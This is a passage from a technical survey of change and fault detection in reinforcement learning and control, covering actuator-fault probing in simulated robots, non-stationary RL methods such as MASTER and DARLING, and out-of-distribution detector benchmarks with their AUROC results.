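A data stream produces readings whether or not anyone looks, but a motor's weakness may be detectable only when the motor moves. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, from September 2026, studies robots whose current policy uses only one of their actuators, the motors that drive the joints. At an unknown time, another actuator weakens and delivers only 35 per cent of each command. The current policy always sends that actuator a command of zero, so the robot moves exactly as before. Later the robot gets a new task that needs one of the unused actuators. Before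 then, the robot can run only a few tests, and it doesn't know which actuator the task will need.

Each test is an eight-step pulse to one actuator. The method, EG-MPT (Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport), predicts how the robot would respond with a healthy actuator and with one weakened to 35 per cent of its strength. Suppose a healthy actuator would move a joint by 10 degrees, and a weakened one by 3.5. If the joint moves by 5 degrees, the response is 5/6.5, or 77 per cent, of the way from the healthy prediction to the faulty one, which suggests that the actuator has about half its strength left. Real responses consist of many numbers, so the method measures how far they have moved along the direction from the healthy prediction to the faulty one.

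The method sorts each result into one of five categories and uses the category to update the probability that each actuator has failed. It then chooses the next pulse by how much that pulse should reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis, relative to its cost. It gives more weight to actuators that future tasks are likely to need. It also uses the exact size of the response in a separate estimate of the actuator's remaining strength, but only if the category is more probable for a faulty actuator than for a healthy one. If the method raises an alarm, it can run two more pulses to improve this estimate.

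The main experiment used six simulated robots, with about 200 faulty trials each. The robots could run one pulse every five rounds, which allowed about three to seven pulses between the fault and the new task. The table gives the percentage of faults detected. One comparison method adapts the approach of Gopalan and colleagues.

| Robot | Unused actuators | Random tests | Adapted bandit rule | Best of five other methods | EG-MPT |
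|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Hopper | 2 | 88 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 75 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 77 | 73.5 |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5 | 6 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5 | 0 | 24 | 16.5 |

The choice of tests matters most when a robot has a moderate number of actuators. With only one or two to check, almost any choice works, and with 16, no method could test most of them in time. Even in the middle range, EG-MPT had no clear advantage on Walker2d. In a separate experiment on four of the robots, EG-MPT's detection rate rose from 20 per cent with two chances to run a pulse to 69 per cent with six, while the rate for random tests rose only from 9 to 17 per cent.

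The adapted bandit rule did badly on some robots, but this isn't strong evidence against bandit rules in general. Gopalan and colleagues designed the original rule for long streams with hundreds of looks, but these robots had time for only a few pulses.

Detecting more faults also doesn't always improve performance on the new task. On Ant, the adapted bandit rule detected only 6 per cent of faults, but its average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.977, slightly higher than EG-MPT's 0.973.

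### When the robot should abstain

Before the new task arrives, EG-MPT prepares a policy for each possible task. It compensates for a weak actuator with larger commands, so an actuator that is known to have half its strength gets double the command. The method then predicts the average return μ and its standard deviation σ, and calculates a lower bound:

L = μ − 3σ

If the predictions are well calibrated, the return should fall below L in at most 10 per cent of cases. The robot uses the new policy if L is at least 0.85 and otherwise abstains. For example, it would use a policy with a predicted return of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, for which L is 0.89. If the standard deviation were 0.04, L would be 0.83 and the robot would abstain. In the main experiment, abstaining meant using the original policy without correction, so the robot still attempted the task.

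The lower bound failed more often than intended. On four of the simulated robots, returns fell below it in 15 per cent of cases. On two-legged walkers with faults of a severity not included in calibration, returns fell below it in 27 per cent of cases, even though the robot abstained 64 per cent of the time.

Only one of the method's three theoretical guarantees holds even if its models are poor. Under this guarantee, errors in the estimate of remaining strength can't affect which pulses the method chooses, when it raises an alarm or which actuator it identifies as faulty. Under the other two, if the model is calibrated, the extra information about strength can't make the best possible decisions worse. None of them ensures that L is correct.

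The method also assumes that only one part has failed and that the response to a pulse weakens steadily as that part weakens. In simulated batteries, the response wasn't linear, and using its exact size made the estimates worse. In a simulated power grid, some corrections required generators to change their output faster than they could. In simulated supply chains where a supplier delivered only part of each order, EG-MPT filled orders about as well as the best alternative but more often marked the system ready when it wasn't. Mild faults were hard for every method because the response to a pulse was barely larger than the noise.

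The robots also ran each pulse from a saved starting position. This is easy in a simulator, but a working machine usually can't stop and reset for every test.

### Faults that feedback hides

A fault can also be hard to see in a part that is in constant use. Suppose a controller keeps a motor at a speed of 100. The speed is g · u, where u is the command and g is the strength of the motor. After each step, the controller corrects half of the error:

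uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + 0.5 · (100 − g · uₜ)

The command stops changing only when g · u = 100, so the speed settles at 100 whatever the motor's strength. If g suddenly drops from 1 to 0.5, the following happens.

| Steps after the fault | Command | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 125 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 176 | 88 |
| 10 | 194 | 97 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 |

Someone who records only the speed has about 20 steps to notice the fault. After that, the average speed is normal again, and noisy readings would fluctuate only slightly differently. If the motor weakens gradually, the controller keeps up and the speed never drops noticeably. A fault is also hard to detect from the rewards of a reinforcement learning agent whose reward depends on how close the speed is to 100, because the better the agent compensates, the less its rewards change.

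Recording the command as well as the speed shows that something has changed, because the command has doubled, but a heavier load could have the same effect as a weak motor. If the load reduces the speed by d, the speed is g · u − d, where g is the motor's gain and u is the command. A command of 200 then gives a speed of 100 either with a weak motor and no load (g = 0.5, d = 0) or with a healthy motor and a heavy load (g = 1, d = 100). Once the system has settled, recording speed and command for longer does little to tell these two cases apart.

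A small test signal can distinguish a weak motor from a healthy one. If an engineer adds 10 to the command for one step, the speed rises by 10 with a healthy motor and by 5 with a weak one, before the controller can react. If the speed readings have a standard deviation of 5, each pulse gives evidence of about 0.5, so reaching the threshold of 13.8 takes about 28 pulses. Pulses of 20 give four times as much evidence, so about seven are enough, but each one pushes the speed twice as far from its target.

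Control engineers call this active fault diagnosis, as opposed to passive diagnosis, which uses only data from normal operation. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) describes the usual requirement that the added signal, called an auxiliary signal, disturb the system's useful output as little as possible. It also cites a 2004 method by Campbell and Nikoukhah for designing signals that guarantee fault detection in certain linear systems.

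*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) gives an example of identifying which of several candidate models, representing normal and faulty behaviour, describes a simulated system under feedback control. Normal operation did not provide enough information for a reliable diagnosis. An algorithm therefore designed an auxiliary signal of limited energy while the system was running. With this signal, the correct model was clear after 400 steps, and the outputs still stayed close to their targets.

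## A combination lock: changes in places a good policy rarely visits

Unlike an engineer who can send a test pulse straight to a motor, an agent can test the reward at the end of a long route only by getting there, and one wrong action may end the attempt. Researchers study this difficulty with environments called combination locks.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING, the method of scheduled random probing mentioned earlier, on a lock with ten states, two actions and five steps per episode. The first action takes the agent to one of two chains of states. In each state of a chain, the correct action moves the agent forward with probability 0.98. The other action sends it to a sink, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Reaching the end of one chain gives a reward of 1, reaching the end of the other gives 0.25, and correct actions along the way earn nothing. The sink gives 0.025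 per step, so an agent that hasn't yet reached the end of a chain may keep choosing the sink.

A random agent reaches the end of a given chain in about 3 to 6 per cent of episodes, depending on whether the last state also needs a correct action. Each additional action the lock requires roughly halves the chance. If the lock required 20 correct actions in a row, a random agent would succeed about once in 1.6 million episodes.

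### Why a good policy stops looking

Suppose one chain, X, gives a reward of 0.5 and the other, Y, gives 0.25. An agent that has learned well follows X every time. Halfway through a run of 1,000 episodes, Y's reward rises to 1. The agent's record stays the same, so this is another dormant drift.

Most learning agents keep trying poor options, but less and less often. The standard form of UCB adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the average of an option it has tried n times in t rounds. If an option is worse than the best one by 0.5, UCB keeps returning to it until the bonus falls to about 0.5, at n = 8 ln t. That makes 74 tries in the first 10,000 rounds but only 37 more in the next 990,000, or about one every 27,000 rounds. The longer the task has stayed the same, the longer the agent will probably take to notice that a poor option has improved.

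The usual measure of the damage is *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for the task as it stands in that episode:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ [ V*ₜ − Vₜ(πₜ) ]

Here Vₜ(πₜ) is the expected total reward of the agent's policy in episode t, and V*ₜ is that of the best policy. If the agent never detects Y and never enters the sink, it earns 0.5 less than the best policy in each of the last 500 episodes, a dynamic regret of 250. Regret is smaller when measured against the best single policy for the whole run. Always following Y would have earned 625, only 125 more than the agent's 500.

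### Inferring a change from performance

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposes a method called MASTER that needs no information about how often or how much the task changes. MASTER uses an existing learner, which must supply an estimated ceiling on reward. As long as the task stays the same, this ceiling is very likely to be at least as high as the best policy's expected reward, and the learner's rewards should approach it as the learner improves.

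Wei and Luo split dynamic regret into two sums, where f* is the best policy's expected reward, f̃ is the ceiling and R is the reward the agent receives:

Σ (f* − R) = Σ (f* − f̃) + Σ (f̃ − R)

The agent can calculate only the second sum, because the first depends on f*, which it doesn't know. The second sum grows when rewards fall short of what the learner expected, for example because X no longer gives rewards. The first grows when Y improves, and Wei and Luo point out that a single learner running from the start can't detect such a change because it so rarely selects poor policies.

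MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the learner at random times. A fresh copy has learned nothing yet, so it tries Y again. For example, a block of 1,024 episodes has 64 slots of 16 episodes, and for a typical learner each of these slots has a one-in-eight chance of getting a fresh copy. There are fewer long slots, but each is more likely to get one. When copies overlap, the one with the shortest slot chooses the actions and the others pause.

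MASTER then runs two tests for departures from the expected performance. When a copy finishes, Test 1 checks whether its average reward was well above the lowest ceiling so far in the block. In the example, the old ceiling would be a little over 0.5, and a copy that had learned to follow Y would earn nearly 1. After every episode, Test 2 checks whether the ceilings have been too far above the rewards on average. If either is true, MASTER restarts from scratch. Wei and Luo prove that with N changes in T episodes, MASTER's dynamic regret grows roughly as √(NT), the best possible rate.

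### Margins that no reward can exceed

"Well above" has an exact meaning in Test 1. The average has to beat the ceiling by at least

54 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) · ρ

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and ρ is the learner's average error over the life of the copy, which MASTER assumes to be no smaller than 1/√T. Test 2 has 18 in place of 54. The table gives the smallest margins these formulas allow, with δ set as high as 1.

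| Length of run, T | Margin in Test 1 | Margin in Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 34.6 | 11.5 |
| 10 million | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 100 billion | 0.16 | 0.05 |

MASTER scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the data can't exceed a margin above 1. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) uses this argument to prove that the detection mechanism needs a run of at least 1.24 billion steps. By the same inequalities, Test 2 could respond from about 80 million steps, but it tests for falling rewards. Test 1, which would have to detect Y, needs at least 1.24 billion.

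The minimum rises from that figure to about 7 billion because Y's improvement beats the old ceiling by at most half a point. Gerogiannis and colleagues, using the error formula that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, put the minimum for a task with just two options at 143 billion.

The regret bound has the same problem. With its constants included, it exceeds T, the largest possible regret over T steps, until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. For 100,000 steps, the bound is about 270 million.

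Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran MASTER on bandits with five options for 100,000 steps, 4,000 times in each setting. It never declared a change, and it did about as well as a learner that restarted at random on 5 per cent of steps. This fits the theory, since MASTER still starts fresh copies at random when its tests don't work. A method that tests the rewards of each option directly declared 8.3 changes on average when there were ten, each moving some options by 0.1 to 0.4. It declared only 1.2 out of ten when the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.05 or less, a small gain in a rarely chosen option, which is hard for any detector to find.

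These results apply to the published constants. Lowering the margins enough would make the tests respond, but it would also void the guarantee, which is the main reason to use MASTER.

The guarantee is in some doubt. In the later of the DARLING paper's two versions, Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in the guarantee's proof. The proof counts how many chances MASTER has to start a fresh copy before one catches the change, and it assumes that each chance has the same independent probability as long as the block is still running. But whether the block is still running depends on which copies have already started, because they affect whether a test raises an alarm and ends the block. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that there is an easy repair and believe the regret bound could be invalid unless someone finds a completely different proof.

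The objection may be less serious than that. Suppose a factory tosses a coin every morning to decide whether an inspector visits, and stops tossing once an inspector finds a fault. If the tosses are still going on after a month, fewer inspectors than usual have probably come, but tomorrow's toss is still fair. Similarly, whether a block is still running depends only on copies that started earlier, so it shouldn't change the chance that a new copy starts now. This only outlines a repair, and a full proof would also have to handle the other conditions that Wei and Luo attach to each chance.

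### How DARLING probes

DARLING also wraps around an existing learner, but it tests the rewards and transitions themselves. For a task with a modest number of states, it works as follows.

1. After each restart, DARLING sets aside one episode in every 1/α for probing, where α is a small fraction.
2. In a probing episode, the agent chooses every action at random. The learner stays frozen and doesn't update from these data.
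3. For each combination of state, action and step, DARLING keeps a history of rewards. For each possible next state it also keeps a history of ones and zeros, which records whether the agent arrived there.
4. Whenever a history gets a new entry, DARLING tests it for a change in its average.
5. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learner, empties all the histories and starts again with slightly more frequent probing.

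The learner stays frozen because its guarantee usually assumes that it chose the actions it learns from. Keeping a separate history for each state and action also prevents changes in the learner's policy, however large, from causing false alarms. DARLING probes on a schedule, unlike the shopkeeper in the earlier example, who fills the shelf because of a suspicion. It could therefore detect Y even though nothing on X looks unusual.

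The test is a *generalized likelihood-ratio* test. Unlike CUSUM, it doesn't need to know the distribution before or after the change. It tries every way of splitting a history of n entries into an earlier part of k entries and a later part, and measures how much better two averages fit than one:

G = max over k of [ k · kl(μ_early, μ_all) + (n − k) · kl(μ_late, μ_all) ]

Here μ is the average of each part, and kl(x, y) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y.

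Suppose the reward at the end of a chain was 1 in the first 14 entries and 0.25 in the next 14. The overall average is 0.625, the two divergences are 0.47 and 0.29, and G is 10.65. In the first version's experiments, which ran for 50,000 episodes, the threshold for 28 entries was 10.41, so this history raises an alarm. With 13 entries on each side, G is 9.89 and the threshold is 10.30, so there is no alarm. If the history already holds 100 entries from before the change, five new ones are enough. An observer who knew that the reward never varies between changes would need only one new entry.

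The paper's general threshold, which comes with a guarantee against false alarms, is far higher. It would require about 95 entries on each side to keep the probability of a false alarm in each history below 1 in 50,000. The lower threshold allows a probability of about 1 in 224 per history. Added up over the lock's 1,100 histories, these probabilities come to 4.9, and a bound above 1 doesn't limit the overall chance of a false alarm.

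### What probing costs

Suppose DARLING probes in one episode out of 20, a random agent has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a certain state, and that state has four actions. The history for one of those actions then gets an entry with probability

1/20 × 1/100 × 1/4 = 1/8,000

per episode. Collecting 14 entries takes 112,000 episodes on average, and if probing episodes earn nothing, the agent gives up 5 per cent of its reward throughout. Probing in every episode would still provide only one entry per 400 episodes.

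The best frequency balances two losses. Probing costs up to αT over T episodes. If each detection needs M probing episodes, the agent also spends about M/α episodes after each of N changes with an outdated policy. The total is at most about

αT + NM/α

which is smallest when α = √(NM/T), and then equals 2√(NMT). In the example, M is 14 × 400 = 5,600. With ten changes in 100 million episodes, the agent should probe about once in 42 episodes, and the two losses together come to 4.7 per cent of the largest possible reward. With ten changes in a million episodes, it should probe about once in four and would lose 47 per cent. Scheduled probing therefore suits long runs with few changes.

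DARLING isn't given N, so it substitutes the number of restarts so far, which makes it probe more often after each alarm.

### When the guarantee applies

DARLING's regret bound has two conditions. The reachability condition requires that a random agent have at least some fixed probability p of visiting each state at each step. The separation condition requires enough episodes between changes to fill the histories, both before a change and after it. If the test needs m entries and there are A actions, the proof sets each of these periods at about

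(1/α) · [ mA/p + A² ln T/(4p²) + √( mA³ ln T/(2p³) + A⁴(ln T)²/(16p⁴) ) ]

For the state in the example, with 14 entries and a run of 100 million episodes, the condition requires about 30 million episodes before each change and 30 million after it. Most of that comes from an inequality in the proof that ignores how rare the visits are. An exact calculation with the same small risk of too few entries gives about 370,000. Either way, the condition excludes most practical uses if p is small.

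When both conditions hold, the dynamic regret of DARLING with a good learner grows as √(SAH³NT), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode, ignoring logarithmic factors. The published bound for MASTER has H⁵ in place of H³, so it is five times as large for a lock with five steps.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that a lower bound for any algorithm grows at the same rate. Their proof uses a tree whose leaves lead to a good or a bad final state. One action at one leaf leads to the good state slightly more than half the time. The problem's designer picks the combination of leaf, action and step that the algorithm tries least in some stretches of the run, and makes it lead to the good state slightly more often than that action does. The algorithm then loses reward either by checking neglected combinations or by missing the improvement, as in the theorem about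 two options that Seznec and colleagues used.

On this basis they call DARLING nearly optimal, but the two bounds don't cover quite the same tasks. Early in an episode on the tree, the agent can only be waiting or near the root, so the tree doesn't meet a condition that every state be reachable at every step. Tasks that do meet this condition might allow less regret.

### Changes that a set of probes can't show

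DARLING can't keep a history for each state in a task with very many states. A second version covers *linear* tasks, in which d known numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, with unknown weights θ. The transition probabilities have a similar form.

With this structure, the agent may not need to visit distant places to detect a change there. If it probes d pairs whose features are linearly independent, meaning that no pair's feature list is a linear combination of the others, then any change in the weights alters the expected reward of at least one of those pairs. A change behind a long chain can therefore show up in the rewards near the start.

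With fewer pairs, some changes can't be detected. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on distance and weight, and the robot probes only jobs with features (0.5, 0.5). If the reward weights θ move from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.3), the average reward for the probed jobs stays at 0.6, while the average for a job with features (1, 0) rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The change in θ, (0.3, −0.3), is orthogonal to (0.5, 0.5), meaning that the products of matching entries add up to zero. In the first version of the paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues show that no algorithm using only the probed data can detect a change in expected reward that is orthogonal to every probed feature list. Probing one job with a different mix, such as (0.6, 0.2), would reveal the change, because its average reward rises from 0.48 to 0.60.

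The same claim about transitions goes a little too far. DARLING tracks the average features of the next state, and a change in transitions can send the agent to different states without changing those averages. DARLING would miss such a change, but an algorithm that recorded the states themselves could detect it.

If each state-action pair has its own feature, what the agent learns about one pair doesn't apply to any other, so it has to probe them all. This is the case in the lock with two chains.

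The two versions of the paper differ on how to choose the probes. The first assumes that a random agent can reach every suitable set of pairs. The later one assumes only that one good set exists, in which each pair receives at least 1/(2d) of a random agent's visits at its step. After every restart, the agent acts at random for a calibration period, and DARLING selects the pairs the agent visited most. The new assumption is still strong, because those d pairs together must receive at least half of all visits.

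### Better rewards, but perhaps not from detection

The experiments in the first version used the two-chain lock and a linear lock with 15 states, seven actions and ten steps. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes. In the abrupt tests on the two-chain lock, the two ends swapped rewards at random times, on average every 76, 660 or 5,700 episodes. DARLING earned the highest total reward on both locks at every rate of abrupt change. It also did well when the task changed gradually, and on the two-chain lock it beat a method that was given the amount of change in advance. Gerogiannis and colleagues state that almost all of these tests violate their reachability and separation conditions, so the results suggest that the method can work when those conditions don't hold.

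It is doubtful, however, that detection explains the results. The first version gives the fraction of probing episodes before the first restart as

α = √(dH) / (2√T (ln T)²)

The first lock has 20 state-action pairs and five steps, and the linear lock has ten features and ten steps, so dH is 100 for both. With 50,000 episodes, α is then one in 5,236, which allows nine probing episodes in the whole run. Under the same paper's threshold, no data can raise an alarm until a history has at least 14 entries. If the experiments used these settings, DARLING never restarted, for much the same reason that MASTER never did. Reading the logarithm as base 10 gives about 50 probing episodes, but only two or three would reach the end of a given chain.

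Perhaps the experiments used a different schedule. Otherwise DARLING's advantage must have come from something else, such as the learner inside it. A simple check would be to run that learner alone and to report the number of alarms and their delays, as the 2024 paper did for bandits.

The choice of changes raises another difficulty. When the two ends of the lock swap rewards, an agent that has learned the better chain receives 0.25 instead of 1 in its next successful episode. The later version adds four environments, and their abrupt changes have the same property.

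| Environment | Abrupt change |
|---|---|
| DeepSea, a chain with one correct action per step | the correct action becomes the wrong one |
| FourRoom, a grid with two goals | the goals swap rewards of 1 and 0.25 |
| NRoom, a row of five rooms | the far reward falls from 1 to 0.6 and the near one rises from 0.1 to 1, or the reverse |
| Forked RiverSwim, two branches against a current | the ends swap rewards of 1 and 0.95 |

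In each case, a well-trained agent loses reward on its usual route. Scheduled probing is necessary when a change improves a place the agent rarely visits without affecting that route, and none of these changes does that.

DARLING also can't easily use the easy evidence, because it tests only data from probing episodes. With one probe in 20 episodes, a given history would gain an entry from the end of a chain in the first lock about once every 700 to 1,400 episodes. The ordinary episodes would have shown the loss at once. Adding them to the histories needn't cause false alarms, but the regret proof relies on keeping the two kinds of data separate, so it would need changes.

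The 2024 bandit experiments suggest that data from the learner's ordinary choices can help detect changes. When the worst option became the best about ten times at random, a detector that relied on UCB's own choices declared 3.8 changes on average. A detector with forced exploration declared 1.5, but its learner was klUCB, a version of UCB that wastes fewer tries on poor options. With klUCB and no forced exploration, the detector declared 1.3. Forced exploration therefore added little here, and the learner made more difference. Some of the declared changes may have been false alarms. Bandits also have no long routes, so forced exploration may matter more in a lock.

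### What random actions still can't do

Random probing reaches places that a good policy neglects, but it reaches distant ones very rarely. For a lock that needs 20 correct actions, with two actions per state and one probing episode in 20, a history at the end of the lock would get one entry in about 63 million episodes. Changing the probing frequency can't solve this, because even an agent that probed in every episode would wait more than 3 million episodes for an entry.

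Random actions also mostly lead to states that are easy to reach. In the lock, most probing episodes end in the sink, where DARLING already has plenty of data. The rules for choosing sensors sample the streams that look most informative more often, but DARLING keeps acting at random whatever its histories contain. The linear form is a partial exception, because in states outside the probe set the agent follows the frozen learner's policy, which may take it further than random actions would.

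An agent that once learned to open Y could check it with less exploration by storing that policy and running it from time to time, much as SWOKS reruns old policies after an alarm. Each run would get through four correct actions in a row with probability 0.98⁴, or 92 per cent, and through 20 with probability 67 per cent. However, one stored policy checks only one route, and it fails if the combination has changed. To find a reward behind a combination it has never learned, the agent would have to explore as if the task were new.

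## Simulated robots with injected faults: are input shifts easier to detect?

In the combination lock, a change at the end of a long route was hard to detect because the agent rarely got there. A robot with a faulty sensor or motor carries the fault wherever it goes, so experiments with such faults can compare input shifts with transition shifts more directly. Researchers train a policy, freeze it so that further learning can't cause false alarms, introduce a fault at a known time, and score detectors trained only on normal runs. They call this problem *out-of-distribution detection* because data recorded after the fault fall outside the distribution of the normal data.

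*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls input shifts *sensory anomalies* and transition shifts *semantic anomalies*. Its scheme has no term for reward shifts.

After every step, a detector produces a score, and a higher score should mean stronger evidence of a fault. Most studies summarize the scores with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step. Suppose the normal scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the faulty ones are 2.5, 4, 6 and 7. The faulty score is higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

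AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it treats each step separately, so a low value doesn't mean that a fault is undetectable. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, and a fault raises their average. An AUROC of 0.6 then corresponds to an average of 0.064 nats of evidence per step, and an AUROC of 0.9 to 1.64 nats. With one false alarm per million steps, CUSUM would need about 215 steps to detect the fault with an AUROC of 0.6 and about 8 steps to detect the one with an AUROC of 0.9.

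### Single observations and transition models

Suppose a cart runs on a ten-metre track and each push moves it one metre. Its wheels then wear, so each push moves it only half a metre. A detector that uses only the cart's current position still receives a number between 0 and 10. A detector that also uses the previous position and the push has evidence of a change, because a push from 4 should move the cart to 5 but moves it only to 4.5.

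PEDM (Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model) trains a group of neural networks on normal runs to predict the next state, as MBCD did on Half-Cheetah. After every step, PEDM draws several possible next states from each network's predicted distribution. Its score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest of these samples, so the score is large only if none of the networks predicted anything close to what happened.

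Simpler detectors score each observation separately. One uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a reading lies from the normal average, relative to the normal spread. These detectors miss a transition shift if the robot keeps visiting the same states about as often as before.

However, a transition shift often changes which states the robot reaches. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated craft that fires one of three engines or none at each step. When an engine command got stuck, the best detector used only the state and estimated how common it was in normal flight. Its AUROC was 0.919, because the stuck command soon took the craft into unusual states.

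A detector that looks at single observations can also miss input shifts. If readings arrive several steps late, each one still looks normal, and the delay shows only when they are compared with recent actions and movements. In a later study by the same researchers, two single-observation detectors scored 0.50 and 0.51 on delayed LunarLander readings, while PEDM scored 0.73.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

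In the later study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared fifteen detectors on LunarLander, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots, and a small version of the arcade game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and froze them. They then trained the detectors on normal runs of each policy and tested them on episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps, with the fault starting a third of the way through.

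The researchers' own method, ACTI (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility), had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. ACTI trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to recover the current state from the next state and action. At each step, it compares the probabilities from the two models and measures how far the result is from its normal value at that point in the episode. It then averages these deviations over the last 20 steps. The table shows some of the results.

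| Detector | What it examines | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | state, action and next state | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | state and next state | 0.949 | 17.5 |
| PEDM | state, action and next state | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | statistics of recent readings | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | current state | 0.827 | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | running total of deviations in each reading | 0.740 | 182.5 |
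| Lyapunov divergence | how fast similar stretches of a run separate | 0.630 | 225.3 |

The second model was meant to cancel out steps that are hard to predict in either direction, but it brought no measurable benefit. With only the forward model, the AUROC was about the same and the alarm came 2.2 steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Averaging over time mattered more. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

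The delays are hard to interpret because the detectors raised so many false alarms. Nearly all of them used a threshold that let about 5 per cent of normal steps trigger an alarm. If these alarms were independent, the first would occur after about 20 steps on average even with no fault, so a delay of 12 steps is unimpressive. Averaged or accumulated scores stay high or low for many steps at a time, so their false alarms come in bursts with longer gaps between them. The delays of different detectors are therefore not directly comparable.

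The choice of threshold can greatly change the results. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, and at least 115 for every fault. The threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, so few faulty steps exceeded it.

The average of 0.958 also leaves out the hardest faults. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues measured how much each of nine faults altered the data in each environment, and dropped combinations whose severity they couldn't control properly. This prevented them from choosing severities that suited their own method, but only four faults qualified in all six environments: added noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the average and spread of the readings, and a stuck actuator. The first three are input shifts, and they were among the easiest faults to detect in OOD-RL-Bench.

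The researchers added these three faults to the recordings after the runs had finished, so the policy couldn't respond to them. A real robot with a noisy sensor would act on the noise, which might make the fault easier or harder to detect.

### Scores that rise without a fault

A detector's score can rise during a normal episode. Suppose a detector's scores for a lander are between 1 and 2 in the air and between 3 and 4 near the ground, where movements are harder to predict. If the fault begins just as the lander gets near the ground, and a study compares scores after the fault with earlier scores from the same episode, the detector gets a perfect AUROC even if the fault has no effect.

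*Matched-time scoring* avoids this problem. For each faulty run, the simulator also produces a twin run with the same random seed but no fault. The study takes its normal scores from the same steps of the twin run, so a rise that happens in both runs no longer counts as detection. With this scoring, the lander's detector would get about 0.5.

In OOD-RL-Bench, the score of the detector based on Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under matched-time scoring. In runs without a fault, it separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.81. In the November study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, flagged a change in runs that contained none.

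Recording the robot's actions also appeared less useful with matched-time scoring. In a pilot with one policy and ordinary scoring, knowing the actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matched-time scoring and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010, though the extra policies may explain part of the difference. A small gain is plausible because the frozen policies nearly always took the same action in the same state. Similarly, in the tree with swapped actions, recording the actions added nothing when the agent always turned left.

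A real robot has no fault-free twin to serve as a baseline, so ACTI compares each score with the average score at the same step across 20 normal episodes. This shortened the detection delay by 16 steps at the middle fault severity, relative to using one average for the whole episode. The method should work best when every episode follows roughly the same schedule.

### The two kinds of fault compared

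The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each fault, using matched-time scoring. The first column of results comes from OOD-RL-Bench and the other two from the November study. A dash means the study gives no separate result.

| Fault | Kind | LunarLander, 8 detectors | LunarLander, 15 detectors | Breakout, 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to readings | input | 0.999 | – | – |
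| Readings drop to zero | input | 0.998 | – | – |
| Average and spread of readings shift | input | 0.997 | – | – |
| Readings shuffled in time | input | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Readings delayed | input | 0.697 | 0.733 | 0.720 |
| Actuator stuck | transition | 0.919 | – | – |
| Every movement scaled | transition | 0.927 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
| Scaling grows gradually | transition | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.847 |
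| Scaling after one action only | transition | 0.636 | – | 0.897 |

In OOD-RL-Bench, the four easiest faults to detect were all input shifts, and for each one at least one detector found it within one step on average. For the transition shifts, the fastest detectors took 27 to 146 steps. This supports the claim by Dick and colleagues that input shifts are easier to detect. But delayed readings are also an input shift, and they were harder to detect than three of the four transition shifts. In Breakout, they were the hardest fault in the table, but the Breakout figures are less reliable because the study imitated transition shifts there by altering the observations returned to the policy.

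The strength of a fault affects detection at least as much as its kind. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement of the lander became 15 per cent larger, and 0.927 when it became 120 per cent larger. Nasvytis and colleagues report a wider range for Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. With a severe external force, PEDM's AUROC was 1.0 and its alarm came after 1.1 steps. With a minor force, its AUROC was 0.59 and the alarm came after 127 steps.

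The severity levels in the OOD-RL-Bench and November studies don't put different faults on a common scale, and it isn't obvious how much sensor noise equals a 15 per cent increase in movement. One option is to compare faults that reduce the agent's reward by about the same amount.

### Matching faults by lost reward

Nasvytis and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They used three levels of noise, which reduced the reward of a policy trained to cope with the noise by about 1, 25 and 50 per cent compared with an undisturbed environment. The input version adds the noise to the observation after each move, and the transition version adds it to the state before the move.

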